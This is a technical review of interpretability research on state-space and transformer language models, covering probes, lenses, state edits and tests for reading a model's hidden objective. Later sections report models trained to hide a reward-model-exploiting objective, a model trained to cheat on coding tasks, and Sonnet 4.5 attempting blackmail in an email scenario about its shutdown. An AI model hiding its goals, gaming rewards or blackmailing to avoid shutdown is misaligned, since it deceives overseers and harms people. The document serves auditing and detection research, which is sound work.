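Projecting the state onto token codes works in the simplified layer because that layer receives the codes directly and sends its output straight to the vocabulary. In the middle of a deep model, the keys and values are hidden states computed by earlier layers, so a researcher has no ready-made list of codes to project onto. If a layer stored an intermediate result or a goal, the researcher would first have to know which vector represents it.

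### How many facts fit

The correct value has to score higher than every other word, and each score contains noise from the other facts. Koren and colleagues show that the noise shrinks as the grid grows, and that the chance of correct recall in their linear layer is about

p = Φ(√(N·D / (F + N)) − √(2·ln V)),

where F is the number of facts, V is the size of the vocabulary, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. When the prompt contains many queries, F counts 1.25 times. With D = 64 and N = 16, the formula gives these probabilities:

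| Facts | Vocabulary | Chance of correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 97% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 81% |
| 64 | 1,024 | 44% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 15% |
| 16 | 50,000 | 84% |

For reliable recall, the size of the grid, N × D, has to grow in proportion to the number of facts but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of facts requires a larger increase in the grid than making the vocabulary almost 50 times as large. Koren and colleagues also prove that no recurrent model with a fixed-size state and fixed numerical precision can reduce the required size by more than a constant factor.

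The trained linear layers followed the formula closely. A full Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinear functions, also followed it once the constant in front of F was halved, a correction fitted to the data rather than derived. The reported result for each network size is the best of several training runs, so the results show what a layer can learn to store, not what a typical run achieves. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall of random keys and values also fell as the list grew. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones had no consistent order, as they would have if recall depended only on state size.

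### Whether the item is missing or unread

Yarden and colleagues found that Mamba does much worse than transformers at looking up a number in a phonebook, even when the name comes before the list. A model given the name first can ignore the other entries and store only ten digits. A full state, the usual explanation when Mamba fails to return an item from a long text, therefore does not seem to explain this result.

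The size of the state seems an unlikely cause here. One layer with Nvidia's values of D = 4,096 and N = 128 could store about 10,000 facts under Koren and colleagues' formula, while a phonebook of 150 entries has 1,500 digits. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes that nothing decays and that the layer stores nothing else.

Yarden and colleagues compared two versions of each phonebook, identical except that one had the word "target" before the entry that the model would need. This flag more than doubled the accuracy of Nvidia's model on long phonebooks, and a second model, Codestral Mamba, also improved. The model could work out from the question which entry it needed, but the flag puts that information right next to the digits.

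They then looked for the cause inside the model. In one experiment, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes to predict the target's profession from the recurrent state. With the flag, the probes did better and succeeded in earlier layers. The gates also differed more between the target's digits and other digits when the flag was present.

Interventions on the gates gave stronger evidence. When Yarden and colleagues ran the unflagged version with the flagged version's gate values at the ten target digits, accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the unflagged level. When they multiplied the gates at those digits by a large constant, accuracy was nearly perfect, and when they reduced them, it fell close to zero. They left the gates of all later entries unchanged, so a stronger write at the target digits was enough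 for accurate recall, even though the later entries still eroded the state.

The gates are too weak because the information about relevance arrives too late. With the flag, a probe could detect from the hidden state within one or two layers that a digit belonged to the target. Without the flag, detection took nearly ten layers, and the gates took several more to reflect the digit's relevance. Correcting the gates improved accuracy most in the early and middle layers, and in some of these the hidden state already marked the digits as relevant while the gates did not.

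Yarden and colleagues conclude that the model fails to store the target properly, not that it fails to read it out. The patching results support a storage problem, since changing the writes alone restored the answer, but they don't show that the target is absent from the state. If the layer stores each profession together with its name, as in Koren and colleagues' table, a single linear probe for all phonebooks can't find the target's profession, because its location in the state depends on the name. A low probe score would then mean that the model hasn't singled out the target, even if the state contained every entry. The digits could also be present but stored too weakly to distinguish from the other entries, which a stronger write would also fix.

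The faint-signal explanation also makes it harder to distinguish bad gating from limited capacity. A layer that doesn't detect irrelevant entries writes them to its state too, which adds noise to what it stored about the target. The experiments show that the task doesn't need a larger state, but a larger state might still help a model that filters badly.

A decoder could recover digits that are faint in the state if it used the right key, but it can't recover digits that the state has lost. Projecting the state of the unflagged run with the model's own query for the target's name, as Koren and colleagues did in their simplified layer, would show whether the digits are faint or lost.

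## Probes and interventions in state-space language models

A Mamba layer produces two vectors at each token. Its output is added to the hidden state at that token and goes to the next layer, while its recurrent state goes to the next token. The recurrent states carry all the information the model keeps from earlier text, except for the few recent inputs that the convolutions keep. In 2024, researchers mostly applied transformer tools to Mamba's hidden states and layer outputs, because transformers have those too. These studies show where a model computes something, but finding out what it carries forward requires decoding or changing the recurrent state, and most of that work dates from 2026.

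### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the place where a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls facts from its training. They ran the same tests on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model continues with "basketball", and if Pelé replaces Jordan, it continues with "soccer". Sharma and colleagues copied single hidden states from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

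effect = (p(patched) − p(Pelé)) / (p(Jordan) − p(Pelé)).

If that probability is 0.80 in the Jordan run, 0.05 in the Pelé run and 0.50 after the patch, the effect is (0.50 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60.

Averaged over 400 facts, the effect was strong in two places: the last token of the person's name, in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt, where it jumped to 1.0 after layer 46 of 64. Transformers show the same pattern. But in Pythia, a transformer, the feed-forward layers matter only at the name, and no component of Mamba specialises in that way.

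Sharma and colleagues also edited facts by changing the model's weights. The method, ROME, treats a weight matrix as a table of keys and values and adds one entry, for example that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England. In 2,000 test edits, it worked across a range of early and middle layers, and best on the matrix that produces the layer's output. Edits to layers after about layer 43 carried over poorly to rephrased prompts. In another test, they replaced the model's computation from subject to answer with a linear formula fitted on five examples. The formula was right more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

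All of these tests read or changed hidden states, layer components or weights. Sharma and colleagues came closest to intervening on the recurrent state when they adapted attention knockout, which blocks the flow of information from one chosen token to another. Mamba's recurrent state mixes all earlier tokens together, and the convolution and its nonlinear function make it hard to remove one token's contribution. Sharma and colleagues therefore blocked a token's influence on all later tokens at once. They did this by replacing the token's input to the convolution and the recurrence with an average, in ten neighbouring layers at a time.

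Sharma and colleagues tested 700 facts by blocking information from chosen words from reaching later tokens. Blocking the words outside the subject's name, which specify the relation (such as "professionally played"), cut the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in the early middle layers. Blocking the whole name lowered it in the earliest layers and again at layers 43 to 48, where the model seems to pass information about the subject to later tokens. The experiment shows in which layers the writes to the recurrent state matter, but Sharma and colleagues did not decode what the layers wrote. Because the experiment blocks information to all later tokens at once, it also can't show whether the last token of the prompt has a special role.

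### Lenses, steering and knowledge that the output hides

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another family of recurrent language models. The tuned lens and the logit lens both read the hidden states. The tuned lens worked much as it does in transformers, predicting the next word better than the logit lens at every layer and improving steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers both lenses mostly show the input word, because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them.

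Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Paulo and colleagues computed the vector as the average activation for answers that show a behavior, such as a wish to avoid being shut down, minus the average for answers that don't. Adding it to the hidden states of a chat version of Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters changed the probability of the behavior by at most 0.15, compared with at most 0.2 in BTLM, a similar transformer. For some behaviors, including sycophancy, steering had almost no effect on either model.

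A steering vector calculated for the recurrent state and added there also changed the behavior of both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the hidden states and the recurrent state together worked slightly better than steering either one alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, probably because changing the hidden states already alters the recurrent state.

In one demonstration, a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model wrote a story about dogs in French after a vector was added to its state once, just before the story began. The vector was the state from a prompt asking for French minus the state from a prompt asking for English. A single change to the recurrent state can therefore act like an instruction for a whole reply. But the state may not have held the instruction throughout, because once the first sentence is in French, the text leads the model to continue in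 French.

The third tool tests whether a probe can read the correct answer from a model's activations when the model's output is wrong. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba on eleven question sets to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best type of probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM.

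These averages combine 0.98 on sentiment questions with about 0.5 on modular addition and squaring. On modular addition, the model's own answers scored only 0.59 even with Alice in the prompt, so there was probably little correct knowledge for the probes to find. On squaring, its answers scored 0.77, but the probes failed to detect that knowledge. All the probes read hidden states, so the results don't show whether the concealed answer also goes into the recurrent state.

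### The indirect-object circuit

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that does a particular job. Researchers often study circuits with the indirect-object task, in which the model must name who receives something. One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right continuation is "Lucas", so the model has to remember three names, identify the two that are repeated and output the third.

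Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, examined a Mamba model with 370 million parameters that gets about 96% of indirect object identification prompts right. They changed one name in the prompt so that the answer changed, ran the model on both versions, and copied vectors from the changed run into the original one. The inputs to layers 0 and 39 mattered most, out of 48 layers numbered from 0. Setting a whole layer's output to zero also showed that these two layers mattered most. About half of the layers could be removed, one after another, with little loss of accuracy.

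Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also identified the layers that move information between tokens. They disabled this movement in every layer and then restored it one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that helped most, until the model was right about 90% of the time. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set of restored layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them, so layer 0 mostly processes each token separately.

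Patching the parts of layer 39's convolution unexpectedly showed that each name enters the layer's recurrence one position late. In the example, "Isaac" enters at the comma, "Lucas" at "and", and "Lauren" at "went". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the model does this.

They also tried to change the answer by editing what enters the recurrence. For each name, they averaged the layer's input over 50 to 100 prompts. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's switched the model's preference to the new name in more than 95% of cases. An average taken from the first name in a prompt also worked for the second or third name, but not for the names in the second sentence. The layer therefore represents a repeated name differently from a new one. The convolution covers only the previous two tokens, too few to detect a repeated name, so an earlier layer must have marked the repetition.

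Most of these tests altered the inputs and outputs of layers, but one replaced the recurrent state of layer 39. Replacing the state at any point from the token after the altered name to the end of the prompt changed the answer, while replacing the layer's output changed it only at the last token. The recurrent state therefore carries the names across the sentence, and someone who read only the layer's outputs would miss most of that storage.

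Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, also found the one-token delay, which they call the off-by-one motif. They compared Mamba with transformers using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, ideally each corresponding to one recognisable feature. Most features were similar in the two architectures, as was the structure of induction circuits, which continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". The circuits differed in that Mamba writes a token's information into the recurrent state at the next position, so a probe at the name's own token would read the state one step too early.

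The circuit study covers one small model, four sentence templates and single-token names. Within those limits, its evidence for layer 39 is strong because several different interventions gave consistent results.

### Reading the recurrent state itself

Attempts to read the recurrent state directly have had mixed results. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested whether the recurrent state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model could serve as a ready-made summary of a text. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained probes on vectors extracted in four ways, across five benchmarks. The layer outputs for different texts pointed in very similar directions, which makes the texts hard to separate. The raw recurrent state did worse, and its representations collapsed completely without a scheme that divides the input into patches.

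Yarden and colleagues trained probes to identify a person's profession, with and without a flag on the entry, and gave each probe a layer's whole state. In Nvidia's model that state contains over a million numbers, so a linear probe for 20 professions has about 21 million weights. A probe this large can memorise a small training set, so the difference in accuracy between the flagged and unflagged versions on new examples is more informative than either accuracy alone.

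Wang and Reid avoided training on labels. They fitted the Jacobian lens, which they had already used on looped models, to the recurrent state, and included the state's effects on later tokens. They tested it on prompts with known intermediate concepts, in six families of tasks. Each score below runs from 0 to 1 and measures how highly a lens ranks the right concept at its best layer. The figures are for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, and the last column scrambles the state's numbers as a control:

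| Task | Hidden state | Recurrent state | Both | Both, with the recurrent state scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Several languages | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Order of operations | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Association | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correcting a typo | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

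The recurrent state scored higher than the hidden state in all six families, although in poetry the combined lens scored barely higher than the scrambled control. In Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3, the state lens scored higher in four or five families.

For the prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border ...", the answer is Canada and the lens target is Seattle, which the prompt doesn't name. At layer 28, the lens ranked Seattle first in the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the hidden states, Seattle fell out of the top 100 at every layer during "its northern border" and returned to first place at the end. Like the names in layer 39, the concept stayed in the recurrent state while there was little sign of it in the hidden states.

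The lens doesn't always find the intermediate answer. On another prompt, about the month of the emerald birthstone, "May" never reached the top 100 in the recurrent state, but the model still answered correctly with 5. Either the model worked out the month only at the end, or the state held it in a form that the lens doesn't show.

Wang and Reid also had the models read lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five at any layer. The count was 7.5 for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2, compared with 2.1 for Pythia's hidden states. It was only 0.3 when they fitted the lens to some of Mamba-1's layers instead of all of them, so the count depends heavily on how many layers the lens covers. A different way of counting gave between 18 and 19 words for both Mamba models. These counts measure what this lens can recover, and the models may remember more.

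### Edits that change a word but not a conclusion

Wang and Reid tested whether the model uses what the lens reads by replacing one concept with another. The standard method exchanges the amounts of the old and the new concept in the vector. If the vector already contains more of the new one, the exchange reduces it. Their corrected method always pushes towards the new concept:

x' = x + |x·a|·(b − a),

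where x is the vector, a is the direction of the old concept and b that of the new one, each of length 1.

The new method worked well on prompts where the edited concept was itself the answer, such as naming a country. Editing both the hidden and recurrent states of Mamba-2 put the new word among the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for the exchange. Editing only the recurrent state also steered the output. The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely fair, because they change the vectors by different amounts.

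Edits worked much less well on questions that required a further reasoning step. If a question depends on Brazil and the edit turns Brazil into Mexico, the answer should change from Portuguese to Spanish, but the edited models often said "Mexico". In Mamba-3, editing only the recurrent state produced the correct new answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both states never did. The three Mamba generations also answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly without any edit, which limited how often the edits could succeed. At least under these edits, content in the recurrent state can thus appear in the output as a word without being used in the reasoning that should follow from it.

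### Several sets of heads pass the same test

The indirect-object study located a mechanism by finding parts whose removal damages performance. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) shows that this kind of evidence can support more than one account of a mechanism. It studies the state sink, a tendency of Mamba's gates to open unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that starts a text. A wide gate overwrites much of the old recurrent state. Transformers have a similar tendency, the attention sink, in which many heads attend to the first token regardless of its content, but it has a different cause.

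Jiang and Zhang's probe compared each Mamba-2 head's average gate input at boundary tokens with its average elsewhere. Heads that responded only to the starting marker are called "specialists", and a model with 2.7 billion parameters has 254 of them, about 5% of its heads. A second probe picked 254 heads by how strongly they activate. Only 13 heads were in both sets, about as many as expected by chance.

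They silenced each set and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. The figures below give the extra loss, in nats, compared with silencing equally many random heads. One extra nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7:

| Heads silenced | First eight tokens of a text | Newlines |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most active heads | 2.40 | 7.34 |
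| Specialists, without the 13 shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active heads, without the 13 shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

A researcher who ran only one probe could have presented its set of heads as the circuit for handling boundaries, with good causal evidence. The newline column is the best evidence that neither set is the only such circuit, because both sets still matter there after the shared heads are removed. At the start of a text, the 13 shared heads account for nearly all of the second set's effect. In a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, the specialists' effect depended on the shared heads in the same way, and silencing the other specialists did less damage than silencing random heads.

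Each probe may have found part of one larger mechanism, so the two sets need not be rival circuits. Silencing a part shows that the model needs it, and a model can need many parts at once, as a car needs both its battery and its fuel pump. As a quick check on any located circuit, Jiang and Zhang recommend running a second, different probe and then silencing the heads that only one of the two probes found.

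They also found that the signal they used to choose the heads doesn't explain why those heads are important. Removing the part of the gate that responds to the input changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats in the specialist heads, while silencing the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. They intervened on gates and head outputs but did not read the recurrent state.

This result does not necessarily contradict Yarden and colleagues, who could make recall of a phone number succeed or fail by changing the gates, because the two experiments differ. Yarden and colleagues changed the gates of all heads at the ten digits that the model had to store. Jiang and Zhang changed only the specialists, left a fixed baseline gate in place, and scored the start of texts and newlines. A gate can be decisive when the model stores a particular item but matter little for handling boundaries.

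In the phonebook task, Yarden and colleagues also corrected the whole hidden state. This raised accuracy about as much as correcting the gates alone, which suggests that the improvement comes mainly from correcting the gates.

The sink heads matter for memory. Jiang and Zhang tested recall of an item hidden in a 1,024-token text. Silencing the specialists cut success from 30 of 30 to none, while silencing a random set of equal size changed nothing. In Mamba-2, silencing other heads with similarly strong gate activity also left recall intact. In Mamba-1, where they silenced individual channels instead of heads, the same control destroyed recall too. They describe Mamba-1 as the simpler case because its specialist channels account for the measured effect on loss, but this control shows that other sets of channels are just as necessary for recall.

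### Tracked worlds, hybrid models and plans

A model that follows a story has to keep track of things that change. If Ana puts a key in a drawer and Ben then moves it to a box, a probe of the recurrent state should place the key in the drawer after the first event and in the box after the second. Yarden and colleagues' work with professions comes close to this, since the model had to connect a person with a fact, but the facts in a phonebook don't change as the model reads.

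Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cite *Othello Mamba*, a 2024 project in which Torres tested Mamba in an experiment first done with a transformer, Othello-GPT. In that experiment, researchers train a network on lists of moves, then use probes to find out whether it represents the board, which changes with every move. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's citation includes no results and no information on whether Torres's probes read the recurrent state. Sharma and colleagues describe another early use of probes, in which Grazzi and colleagues gave Mamba examples of a numerical function and decoded its intermediate predictions. The error fell fairly steadily from layer to layer. Those probes show that the model refines its estimate across layers, but not what it remembers from one token to the next.

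None of these studies looks for a belief state, which is a set of probabilities over the situations consistent with the text. If the story says only that Ben put the key in the box or the bag, a belief state would assign some probability to each.

Many deployed models are hybrids that combine state-space and attention layers. Wang and Reid tested one, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, which has 52 blocks and 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. In this model, the state lens recovered 3.1 earlier words from the 80-word lists, the fewest of any recurrent model they tested.

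However, edits to its recurrent state were very effective. Wang and Reid inserted a concept into the state and asked the model to name it. They started the model's reply for it with words accepting that something was there. The model named the concept in 93 of 99 trials, but in none when they inserted it into the hidden states instead. The same test succeeded in 49 of 101 trials on Mamba-3, in 4 of 99 on Mamba-2 and never on Mamba-1. Because the prompt supplied the start of the reply, the test doesn't show that the model would notice the insertion by itself.

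Concepts are also harder to find in a hybrid. Its attention layers store their own record of every earlier token, which Wang and Reid's lenses for the hidden and recurrent states don't read. A concept that neither lens finds may still be in that record. Jiang and Zhang left hybrids out of their study, so the direct evidence on hybrids here comes from one model.

These studies recovered names, professions, words from a list and bridge concepts such as Seattle from recurrent states, or showed that the states carry them. None decoded a plan or a subgoal. Paulo and colleagues added the difference between two instructions to a recurrent state, and the model then produced compliant text, but they did not try to decode an instruction from the state.

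## Reading a plan or an objective from a hidden state

Unlike a stored concept such as "Seattle", an objective shapes choices the model hasn't made yet. Showing that a tool has recovered an objective therefore requires evidence from those later choices as well as from the hidden state.

### A test for a carried objective

Suppose a model plans a delivery route and writes only the name of each stop. In one run it tries to finish early, and in another it tries to save fuel. Both runs choose the same first six stops, so you can't tell them apart from the text up to that point. They diverge at the seventh, where the fastest road is a long motorway and the most fuel-efficient is a short lane.

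A researcher who claims to have read the aim must be able to name it from the state at, say, the third stop. A harder test is to copy that state from the fuel run into the early-finish run. If the model then takes the lane and keeps saving fuel at later forks, the state carried the aim. Some of those forks should not have appeared in the fuel run, because a state that held only a list of upcoming stops would also pass this test on the original map. As a control for damage from the copying itself, copying in a state from another early-finish run should change nothing.

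Producing two runs with the same text and different aims takes some care. A Coconut or CODI model always gives the same thoughts for the same question, so something other than the visible text has to differ. The difference could come from chance, as with Huginn's random starting state or the sampled thoughts in Kim and colleagues' method. It could also come from the weights, if someone trained one copy of the model towards a different aim, or from an instruction given to the model earlier and hidden from the monitor. A pure state-space model suits this last design, whereas in a transformer the researcher would also have to block attention to the instruction.

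A failed transplant is hard to interpret when the two models have different weights. The receiving model may recompute its own aim at the next token, much as Huginn recomputes its content from the input on every loop, so the copied state could fade even if it carried the aim.

### The closest work on models that carry state

As of October 2026, none of the experiments on Coconut, CODI, looped models or state-space models in the preceding sections had completed this test. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), on detecting misaligned reasoning in continuous-thought models, is the closest in subject. It attributes both the efficiency of these models and the safety concerns about them to the thoughts having no built-in textual meaning. Detection covers only the first half of the test. A classifier could separate misaligned runs from ordinary ones by picking up the topic of the request, and only a transplant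 would show that the thoughts contain the goal itself.

Among recurrent models, the closest thing to a transplant is the French story that Paulo and colleagues got from RWKV, but the text itself could have sustained the behavior. An instruction that leaves no trace in the early text, such as "mention the sea in the last line", would better test whether the state stores an objective.

Asking a model what it is aiming at is not a reliable way to find out. Wang and Reid ran eleven families of interventions on the looped models Ouro and Huginn, all using concepts that a word can name. Huginn named concepts that it had computed itself in 98% of cases, but it never reported a concept that the researchers had inserted (0 of 97). Ouro, which is trained with a word read out at the end of every loop, could report inserted concepts. But edits to existing content steered both models. A transplanted aim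 might therefore change what a model does without the model reporting it.

### How far ahead a transformer's states look

Research on ordinary transformers has gone further with plans. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained transformers with the architecture of a small GPT-3 and measured how much the hidden states of a prompt have in common with the states that later produce each token. Their measure is mutual information,

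I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

summed over all pairs of values of A and B. Suppose A and B each take two values equally often. If they always match, knowing one removes all doubt about the other, which is 1 bit. If they match 75% of the time, the figure is about 0.19 bits, and at 50% it is zero.

Hidden states contain too many numbers for this calculation, so a second network compressed each group of states to one entry in a fixed list of codes. One code summarized everything the model had computed on the prompt in all layers but the last. Another summarized the final-layer state that produced each generated token. The researchers then counted how often the codes occurred together and compared the results within each task.

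On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell quickly, to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens after the first. It did not fall quickly on a path-finding task, in which the model read a list of edges and had to write a route of four or six nodes from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For the four-node routes, the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

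The measured horizon depends on how the hidden states are compressed. If a model always picks its likeliest token, the prompt determines every later token, so hidden states that preserve the prompt contain full information about all of them. A coarse summary of those states retains less information about tokens further ahead. The method can therefore show that some tasks make later steps prominent, but not where planning stops. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues decline to interpret the figures as a direct measure of planning.

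They also asked whether the states keep alternatives alive. Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy, with no shared nodes between the correct routes and the decoy. For problems that the model solved, they compared the prompt code's information about the correct route it didn't take with its information about the decoy:

| Training method | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
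|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios exceed 1, so the states distinguish a usable route from a useless one. The ratio depends more on route length than on accuracy, because the second model is nearly as accurate on long routes as on short ones, but its ratio is more than two thirds lower on the long routes. Nobody changed a state in these experiments, so the unused route might be present in the states without affecting the choice.

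The pipeline needs no labelled objectives, but the researcher must know the alternative routes to run the branch test. It yields averages over a dataset and can't decode the plan behind a single prompt. The experiments covered only transformers without continuous thoughts. Applying the pipeline to Coconut or CODI would be straightforward, using the codes of the thoughts instead of the codes of the prompt.

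### A planned word that changes the words before it

The lens that Wang and Reid fitted to looped and state-space models comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens averages a state's effects on the current token and all later ones, so it ranks words by how strongly the state disposes the model to produce them at some point.

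Their best example of a plan is a rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the state held a later target and the model chose earlier words to suit it.

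This comes close to transplanting a plan, though the target is only one word, a few tokens away. In another case, the prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B and the last outcome, and the model had to decide whether to repeat its choice. The lens showed "repeat" or "switch" words as appropriate, and swapping them between two prompts reversed the choice. This strategy covers only a single move, and the prompt named both options.

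Swapping intermediate concepts also redirected reasoning on a set of 50 two-step questions. The answer fit the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Wang and Reid's edits to Mamba rarely changed the answer in this way. The lens therefore seems to reveal more usable content in these transformers, though the models also differ greatly in size and skill.

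Gurnee and colleagues then separated each concept's vector into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. In trials where the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it, swapping the first part for another item's brought that other item into the top five outputs 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

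The lens misses other processing that affects behavior. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its states. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, although the lens had shown "Spanish" in that case too, so a language name can be readable without guiding the output. In a similar test, the model broke its lines at the right width while the lens showed no numbers. An aim that training has made automatic could, like this line count, guide the output without being readable.

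### Models trained to hide an objective

To check an audit's result, researchers need a model whose objective is already known. Gurnee and colleagues used one that Marks and colleagues had trained to believe that reward models, which score a model's replies during training, have fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model writes replies that fit these biases and hides that it does so.

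At the start of the trained model's replies, the lens's top 25 words regularly included "reward" or "bias". This happened on requests that touched on a bias, such as one for a banana bread recipe, on questions about the model itself, and on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens found neither word in the trained model.

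The two models received the same text and worked towards different objectives, and a tool detected a difference, so this audit meets the first half of the test. But the count doesn't show whether those words drive the behavior. Testing that would require removing or transplanting them. The words also don't identify the objective, since "reward" and "bias" fit a model that tries to exploit biases in its training as well as one that tries to avoid them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives a collection of concepts without the relations between them.

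They fitted the lens without any examples of the objective, but they had to know which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know would see those words scattered among "ai", "chat" and "assistant". Comparing the readings with those of a clean model would help, but a deployed model with an unknown objective may not have a clean version.

Gurnee and colleagues' second audit suggests caution about reading intentions from these words. MacDiarmid and colleagues had fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, trained it by reinforcement learning until it cheated often, and then given it safety training. Gurnee and colleagues counted deception words, such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", at the start of replies to 40 ordinary coding requests. They found almost none for the baseline and many for the cheating model, and safety training only partly reduced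 the number.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes these readings as the model's malicious goal. However, the words were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Some of the signal may therefore reflect what the model had read about cheating rather than a goal it was pursuing. A model trained on documents that condemn the same tricks would be a useful control.

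In a third experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of the executive's plan to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, along with "leverage" and "threat". With its hidden states intact, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers deleted the directions for a list of words about tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. So a silent assessment of the situation influenced a long chain of behavior. However, the experiment removed a belief about the situation rather than a plan or an objective, and the researchers had chosen the list of words by inspecting the lens on the same six prompts.

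Researchers have tried the Jacobian lens on looped and state-space models, but only for named concepts. An experiment could test both halves together by training a CODI or Mamba model with a known hidden objective, repeating the word counts, and adding a transplant.

### Decoders that answer in words

A list of single words can't express a conditional plan such as "finish early unless it rains", so some decoders produce sentences about a hidden state instead. LatentQA does this, as does *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations.

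The oracle's prompt contains the activations' layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question in plain language. The researchers insert the activations at the placeholders in the oracle's first layer, and the oracle writes an answer. Its training tasks include yes-or-no classification, predicting the words before or after the activations, and answering questions about a system prompt. The input can also be the difference between two activation vectors.

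That last option suits the delivery test. A researcher could subtract the early-finish run's state from the fuel run's and ask the oracle what the model is trying to achieve. The oracle would need no labelled examples of that aim, since it was trained on instructions in general. But those instructions were written out in system prompts. An aim the model acquired in training never appears in the context, so an oracle that can identify written instructions may still fail to identify it.

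The oracle is also a language model, so it can produce a plausible answer from very little information. Gurnee and colleagues list this and cost as drawbacks of free-text decoders. Testing the oracle on pairs of runs with the same aim would show how often it reports a difference in aim where there is none.

Continuous thoughts pose a further difficulty because the oracle trains on activations from passages of text, and thoughts may be quite different. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that CODI passes each thought through a small extra network before reusing it. An oracle for these models would probably need training on thoughts, with questions whose answers are known from the problem.

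Another approach does not rely on words. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) analyzes the lens matrix itself using the Bayes filter, which updates the probabilities of a hidden variable as new evidence arrives. It reports that in transformers, the matrix's main directions, which can be found without labels, match independent components of the variables the model has to infer. This could help researchers read an objective that no single word describes. However, the paper confirms the match by fitting an encoding from variables the researchers already know, so they would still have to work out what a direction in an unfamiliar model means.

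### How much a decoded word leaves unread

The six thoughts of a GPT-2 Coconut or CODI model contain 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. At 16 bits each, they have a nominal capacity of 73,728 bits. Decoding each thought into one word from a vocabulary of 50,257 gives at most log₂(50,257) ≈ 15.6 bits per thought, or about 94 bits for all six, which is 0.13% of the nominal capacity.

The logit lens itself loses little of the rest, provided that someone keeps all 50,257 scores. Most of the loss comes when a reader looks only at the top of the list:

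| Taken from each thought | Bits from six thoughts |
|---|---|
| Every bit of every number | 73,728 |
| One reliable bit per number | 4,608 |
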